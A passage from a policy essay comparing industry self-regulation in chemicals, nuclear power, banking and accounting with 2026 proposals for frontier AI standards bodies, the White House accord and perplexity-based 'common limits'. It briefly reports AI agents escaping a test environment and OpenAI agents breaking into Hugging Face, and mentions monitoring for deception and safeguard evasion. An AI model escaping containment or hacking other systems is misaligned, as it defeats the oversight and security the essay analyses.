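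This case is uncomfortably close to frontier AI. The banks had public rules, a public formula and a supervisor who approved their methods, but the supervisor still depended on numbers from the banks, and those numbers determined the banks' costs. AI developers have more freedom, since they usually choose the threshold as well as the measurement.

#### The output floor

Basel III's correction, which regulators agreed in December 2017, limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. The bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) twice, once with its models and once with standard weights that regulators set. It must then use whichever is higher, the model's figure or 72.5% of the standard one:

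RWA = max(RWA from models, 0.725 × RWA from standard weights)

If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €55 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. At a basic requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.4 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025, and it will reach its full level in 2030, more than two decades after the EU let banks use their own models.

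The floor prevents the largest understatements but not smaller ones. It doesn't affect a bank whose models give €80 billion when the true figure is €95 billion. Behn and colleagues also doubted that making Basel more complex would make banks safer, and preferred simpler, more transparent rules.

A similar floor could work for AI. A developer would keep its own detailed risk assessment, but if its model showed dangerous knowledge on a simple public test, it would have to apply certain safeguards whatever the assessment concluded. The test would be crude and would sometimes require safeguards for a harmless model, but that may be worth accepting to keep companies from using their own assessments to justify skipping every precaution.

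### Accounting: a public right to say no

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a private body in London. It is more independent than a trade association, although accountants and companies follow its work closely and lobby it hard. Since 2005 EU law has required listed companies to use its standards in their group accounts, but each standard becomes law only after the EU endorses it:

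1. EFRAG, a European advisory group, examines the IASB's text and advises the Commission.
2. The Commission considers whether the standard would give a true and fair view of a company's finances, serve the European public good, and produce information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable.
3. A committee of member states votes on the Commission's draft regulation.
4. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object. If neither does, the Commission adopts the standard as EU law.

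The EU can reject a standard or adopt it with parts left out. Accountants call these omissions carve-outs. In November 2004 the EU adopted IAS 39, a standard on financial instruments, with two carve-outs. One removed an option to value almost any financial instrument at its market price. Banking supervisors disliked this option partly because a bank in trouble could report a profit as the market value of its own debt fell. The IASB narrowed the option in 2005, and the EU then accepted it.

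The first carve-out led to a better standard, but the other gave some banks more lenient treatment by relaxing the rules on hedging. Hedging means using one financial contract to offset the risk of another. French banks in particular had complained that the rules would make their profits look erratic. The exception is still available more than twenty years later.

Governments can also use their right to reject a standard as a threat. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, with the EU prepared to make another carve-out, the IASB changed its rules within days and without its normal consultation. The change let banks reclassify some assets and avoid reporting losses on them. Public control gave elected governments the last word, but they used it to help the banks when investors most needed to know how bad things were.

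Endorsement would let a government accept the Forum's test methods for AI while rejecting a weak threshold. But the endorsing body would also need the power to add requirements, which the EU lacks over accounting standards, because deleting a clause from a safety standard usually makes it weaker. Some countries could go beyond an international minimum for AI without doing harm, whereas investors want every company to use the same accounting rules.

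### What carries over to frontier AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They base these lessons on regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They make five recommendations to industry bodies such as the Forum and two to national regulators. They argue that voluntary initiatives can be important in governing frontier AI because they use the companies' own expertise and resources.

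That is a reasonable conclusion from those two industries, but Simpson and colleagues chose them partly because industry groups had been key to improving safety there. Their case for voluntary initiatives might have looked weaker if they had included the chemical industry.

Aviation shows how voluntary cooperation can work under a strong regulator. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government also formed a joint safety team in the late 1990s. By the team's own account, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, though new equipment and compulsory rules also contributed.

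The table sets the four main cases beside frontier AI.

| Condition | Chemicals, 1989–2004 | Nuclear power | Banks under Basel II | EU accounting | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Insurance costs; pressure from peers; closure by the NRC | Supervisors could require more capital | National authorities enforce adopted standards | None from the Forum; fines under EU and state laws |
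| Outside inspection | Not compulsory | INPO and the NRC | Supervisors approved the models | Auditors check the accounts | Mostly voluntary; Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Regulator in reserve | For pollution laws, but not for the code | Yes | Yes, but dependent on the banks' numbers | Yes | The Commission in the EU; weaker in the US |
| Shared liability | Reputation only | Yes, by law | None formally | None | Reputation only |
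| Public control over adoption | None | Over legal rules, but not INPO's | Over the formula, but not the estimates | Yes, for each standard | The EU endorsed its Code; none over the Forum's reports |
| Result | No faster fall in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents | Probably safer plants | Models understated risk | Common rules with some exceptions | Too early to judge |

Frontier AI standards have more legal backing than Responsible Care had, but they lack INPO's inspections and shared liability. Governments could create shared liability by requiring every frontier developer to pay into a compensation fund after a catastrophe at any of them. Each company would then have a financial reason to ask what its rivals were doing.

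Frontier developers are few, which should make this easier, as it did for the utilities. But King and Lenox point out that regulation limited economic competition between utilities, so they had less to lose by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. In a body with six members, expelling one would also be drastic, and a large member could threaten to leave if the inspections became too strict.

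AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. A reactor works in much the same way for decades, so an inspection every 17 months can be enough. An AI developer may release several models in those 17 months, and its unreleased models can do damage too. INPO's schedule would therefore be far too slow for AI, and inspectors would probably have to work inside the companies.

Measurement is the hardest difference to overcome. Companies had to report their emissions to the government, so researchers could show that Responsible Care had failed to reduce pollution. They could also show that the banks' models were wrong, because borrowers defaulted. Catastrophes are too rare for such a check. Suppose a developer claims that its models have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, but the real chance is one in 1,000. Ten years without a disaster would be 99.9% likely if the developer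 were right and 99% likely if it were wrong, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the claim was true. Near misses, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, happen often enough to count. A regulator that received reports of them from every developer could at least see whose safeguards were failing more often.

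## Would an industry standards authority make the minimum binding?

American nuclear operators listened to their own inspectors partly because a public regulator could close a plant. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies proposed several ways to set standards for frontier models and disagreed mainly about how much power a government should have.

### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up an AI standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. It would be modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. The AI industry would provide most of the money, since the body would need a lot of computing power and salaries that attract first-rate researchers. The federal government would oversee it, and its board would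 include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The review would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and thresholds. A model that meets them counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Labs to test the model for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and other fields. Further tests look for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards.
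4. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the American market.

The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter. It would consult developers on the early tests, but would later write tests they had not seen, so that they could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

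This would be a large improvement on the Frontier Model Forum's reports, because someone other than the developer would choose the tests and interpret the results. But Hassabis doesn't specify a pass mark or say who would decide when the tests were good enough to make compulsory. A developer that opposed compulsory testing could prolong the voluntary stage by disputing the results.

The moving definition of a frontier model has the same weakness as the Seoul wording. Suppose a model that scores 70 turns out to help novices make a pathogen, and a year later the body raises its threshold from 70 to 85. A developer could then skip review and publish the weights of a model that scores 75. The body could prevent this by keeping a second, fixed threshold for dangerous abilities.

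A review before release would also not cover what happens inside a company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that same month were running on an unreleased model. Hassabis wants frontier developers to maintain strong internal security, but he would have the body encourage this rather than require it.

Hassabis hoped to have the body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and described his talks with the Trump administration as positive. Fortune (2026) reported endorsements from Microsoft head Satya Nadella and several other technology executives. Endorsing the general idea commits an executive to little, though, and the administration's support turned out to be weaker than Hassabis had hoped.

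### How FINRA makes its rules stick

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation, licenses the people who sell securities, and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its power comes from federal law, which requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can discipline FINRA itself.

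The penalties can be substantial. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million more to customers. Expulsion is worse, because the firm can then no longer legally do most of its business.

Expulsion from a voluntary body would have nearly the opposite effect. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, half of it in the United States, and could make an extra $300 million by skipping a review and releasing a model a month early. If a voluntary authority expelled it, the developer would keep the $300 million and would no longer have to follow the authority's rules. If the law required developers to pass the review before selling in the United States, skipping it would put $20 billion a year at risk.

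The table shows which of FINRA's features the two AI plans keep.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body | Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | Unconfirmed |
| Public overseer | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, no access to the American market | Unconfirmed |
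| Reach abroad | Foreign brokers that serve American investors, with exceptions | Foreign frontier models deployed in the United States | Companies that agree to join |

Hassabis's proposal keeps FINRA's funding model and public overseer, but it postpones compulsion and doesn't mention fines. The delay is defensible because a test that might not work shouldn't keep products off the market. But until the compulsory stage begins, the body he proposes would have no more power over a reluctant developer than the Forum has.

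In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review. An AI authority that could keep a model off the American market would face the same objection, so it would need a federal agency above it for legal as well as political reasons.

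### The companies' own plan

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without that agency. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body. About ten days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to create it without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted a federal overseer, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

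Most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from The Information's unnamed sources, and Stan's outlet could not independently verify their account. The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its founders had discussed several well-known people as possible chief executives by late September, but no one had confirmed a formal launch by early December.

The authority would set standards for testing models before release, set standards for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Incident reporting could be the most useful of these if every member had to report its near misses in the same format, so that outsiders could compare them.

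Certifying auditors is more delicate, because the body that decides who may audit a developer also influences how strict the audits are. American accountants largely supervised their own auditing until 2002, when Congress gave that supervision to a new board under the SEC. It did so after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. An industry authority that certified AI auditors would start with the kind of self-regulation that Congress abandoned. It could still be useful, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 and no public body yet certifies anyone to do them.

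Meta opposes a joint authority, and it is unconfirmed whether Microsoft, Amazon or xAI would join. Nadella endorsed a body with federal oversight, which this one lacks. An authority with three members could still cover much of the frontier, but it would leave out Meta, which has released open-weight models, and every Chinese developer.

It is also unclear how the authority would fit with the Forum, to which all three founders belong. The Forum could sensibly describe good practice, and the authority could turn part of it into requirements that an auditor can check. The authority would then have to choose the numbers that the Forum has left blank.

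The authority's relation to CAISI, the American government's testing centre, is equally uncertain. The two could easily duplicate each other's work on cyberattacks and biology. A private authority would need the government's help with nuclear weapons, because the most relevant information is classified and the authority's staff could not lawfully write realistic tests without clearance.

### What competition law allows

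The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Joint rules on measurement are usually easy to defend. If three developers agree on how to test models on questions about pathogens, each can still release what it likes, and customers can compare the models more easily. An agreement to report incidents or exchange warnings about security flaws should also be safe, as long as the companies don't use it to discuss prices or product plans.

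Certification is riskier because it can keep rivals out. In the 1980s an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where they narrowly defeated the proposal. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company behind the scheme could be liable under the antitrust laws, even though governments routinely wrote the association's code into law. A standards authority run by companies that keep their weights private could face a similar claim if no open-weight model could pass its tests. Such tests might be justified, since anybody can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but a court would examine who had voted for them.

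Limits on release carry the most legal risk. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that it could ban its members from competing on price because cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. Competitors may not justify an agreement to compete less by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to delay their models because the race had become too fast would be making much the same argument.

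A court might see a difference, because the engineers suppressed price competition for all work, safe or unsafe. A rule that withholds approval from models that fail a specific safety test looks more like an ordinary product standard. But a company that is wrong about this may have to pay three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers have a strong reason to advise against agreeing to such a rule.

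FINRA faces less risk of antitrust liability because the SEC supervises it. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that exchanges could fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had put the practice under the SEC's control. When the three AI companies gave up on federal oversight, they therefore lost their best route to an antitrust defence as well as a way to compel compliance. An executive order alone might not have provided either, since the exemption in *Gordon* rested on a statute.

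There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The two American antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024. One reason they gave was that the guidelines failed to address technologies such as AI (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026). In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and argued that collaboration in AI can sometimes increase competition.

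Dario Amodei requested an antitrust waiver to try to remove this uncertainty, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was suspicious of the request and will probably be hard to persuade. In August he cited near-weekly releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as evidence of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement to slow down would reduce the frequent releases he was praising.

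His suspicion would be reasonable if the companies wanted a general permission to coordinate, but a waiver could be much narrower. It might cover testing standards and incident reports, and allow a joint delay only if a public agency had approved it for a fixed period. Congress would probably have to pass it, because the FTC can promise not to sue but can't stop a state or a competitor from suing.

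European competition law creates another difficulty for an international authority. The European Commission's guidelines treat a joint standard as normally harmless to competition if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, access is fair, and companies have no obligation to comply. An authority that required compliance would fall outside this safe harbour. The requirement could still be lawful, but the companies would have to show that its benefits outweighed the harm to competition.

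### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company will:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems;
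- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to check it again;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the reports and making sure that someone fixes the problems.

The first layer is wider than Hassabis's review because it covers training, where several of the year's worst incidents began. The rest resembles how public companies control their accounts. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a lawyer's reading, supports the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls, but points out that the accord carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge.

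Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those dates, taken from a White House statement.

| By | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
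| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check than most of the promises companies made at Seoul or Paris, since a company either will or won't have hired an auditor by New Year. But the auditor may have little to work with at first, because the minimum standards aren't due until a month later, and the board committees may be reviewing compliance with standards that are only days old.

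Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to establish the standards and best practices themselves. Kumari observes in *US AI accord* that the government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. It isn't clear whether the "minimum internal standards" will be one text for all six companies or six separate ones, though the word "internal" suggests six. In that case the audits, like those in Illinois, would check each company only against its own rules. The four layers also don't require a company to publish its auditor's findings.

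If the six agreed on a single text, they could better claim to speak for the American industry than the planned authority could, because Meta and xAI would be part of the agreement. But Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, are not signatories. The American companies could soon be writing standards in the Forum, in the planned authority, under the accord and, for some of them, at the Appia Foundation. With so many venues, a company can more easily favor whichever has the least demanding standards.

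The president's signature makes a federal antitrust lawsuit over the companies' meetings less likely while he is in office. But it doesn't create an exemption from antitrust law, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

### Could any of the designs bind a foreign developer?

The heads of the leading companies have also proposed quite different arrangements. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, but they disagree about who should have final authority.

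#### Amodei's agency

Amodei wants a federal agency based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft may carry passengers. The agency could block a model's release from its first day. Models above a computing threshold would undergo compulsory third-party audits in four areas, which Coin Insider lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The agency could also reverse a release.

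This design avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a government order isn't conspiring with its competitors. It also avoids the long voluntary stage in Hassabis's plan. But like most new regulators, it would need Congress to create and fund it, and it would have to compete for experts with companies that can easily pay them more. A president could also misuse the power to block a model, for instance against a company whose owner had criticised him. A right of appeal to the courts would reduce that risk.

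Amodei's agency could fully control an American developer, including what it releases abroad. It could also keep a foreign developer's model out of American products, which matters to any company that wants American customers. It would have much less power over a developer in Hangzhou that publishes weights for free. The agency could order American websites to remove the files, but people could download them elsewhere and would soon bring copies back into the United States.

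Hassabis's body would reach the same limit once its review became compulsory. He intends it to cover frontier models from any country, whether open or closed, and access to the American market would give companies such as Mistral or Samsung a real incentive to comply. FINRA is similarly limited. It can discipline a foreign firm that sells to Americans without an exemption, but it doesn't regulate a broker in Frankfurt who sells only to Germans. That causes Americans little trouble because a bad broker in Frankfurt mostly harms his own clients, but a dangerous AI model released there could harm people in any country.

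#### Altman's international forum

Altman favours an international forum under American leadership. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, he called for national and international standards, the day after 21 countries and the European Union asked for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reports. His company has also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

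A forum of governments is the only one of these designs that could bind a Chinese developer at home, and it would do so through Chinese law. DeepSeek would have to comply with a threshold if China joined the forum, agreed to the threshold and made it law. If China stayed away, DeepSeek could treat the forum's standards as foreign advice. American leadership makes the plan attractive in Washington but gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Governments also need years to agree on standards. A forum that began with incident reporting, where both sides gain from a warning, might achieve more than one that began with limits on development.

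#### Zuckerberg's company-by-company approach

The accord partly reflects Mark Zuckerberg's view that developers don't need to coordinate. Its opening, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", and Zuckerberg praised it as "a significant positive step".

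His approach raises no antitrust problem, doesn't let three companies set the terms for everyone else, and keeps one company's mistake from becoming part of everyone's standards. But it binds only the company that writes the rule, so developers with lower standards, at home or abroad, can carry on as before. It might work better alongside strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm its models caused even if it had been careful. Even then, liability would do little to deter a foreign company with no American assets.

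#### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's proposal for limits based partly on perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for "common limits" that no developer would cross until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding or monitoring models. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

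Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) throughout a text. If the text has N tokens and the model gives the correct ones the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If he is using natural logarithms, as in this formula, a model at 0.7 gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 50%.

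Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 1,050 for both. The first splits the document into 1,400 tokens and scores 0.75. The second splits it into 1,600 and scores 0.66, so it would be past the limit while the first was still short of it. Developers could correct this by dividing by the number of characters, which is the same for both. They would also have to use the same text, one that neither model had seen in training.

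The proposal still lacks detail. Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, though he warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. Altman strongly backed the proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed perplexity as one candidate for the better measures the field needs, and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

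Common limits would address the stability problem more directly than the other voluntary plans, because each developer would hold back only as long as the others did. They would also be the hardest to defend under antitrust law. Competitors would be agreeing not to build a better product, and they would justify this by arguing that an unrestrained race is unsafe, much as the engineers argued in 1978 that cheap bids were unsafe. An agency with Amodei's powers could lawfully impose the same limits if Congress authorised it. Such a law became somewhat more likely in November, when Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, but Trump still opposes broad restrictions on AI development.

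Outside the United States, common limits would bind only the developers who accepted them. A Chinese company would have to reveal its perplexity scores to American rivals and trust the scores they reported in return. It would have more reason to accept if it was close to the limit and feared what the others might build. A company well behind the leaders could sign at once, since the limit wouldn't affect it for months, but its promise wouldn't really be tested until it caught up.
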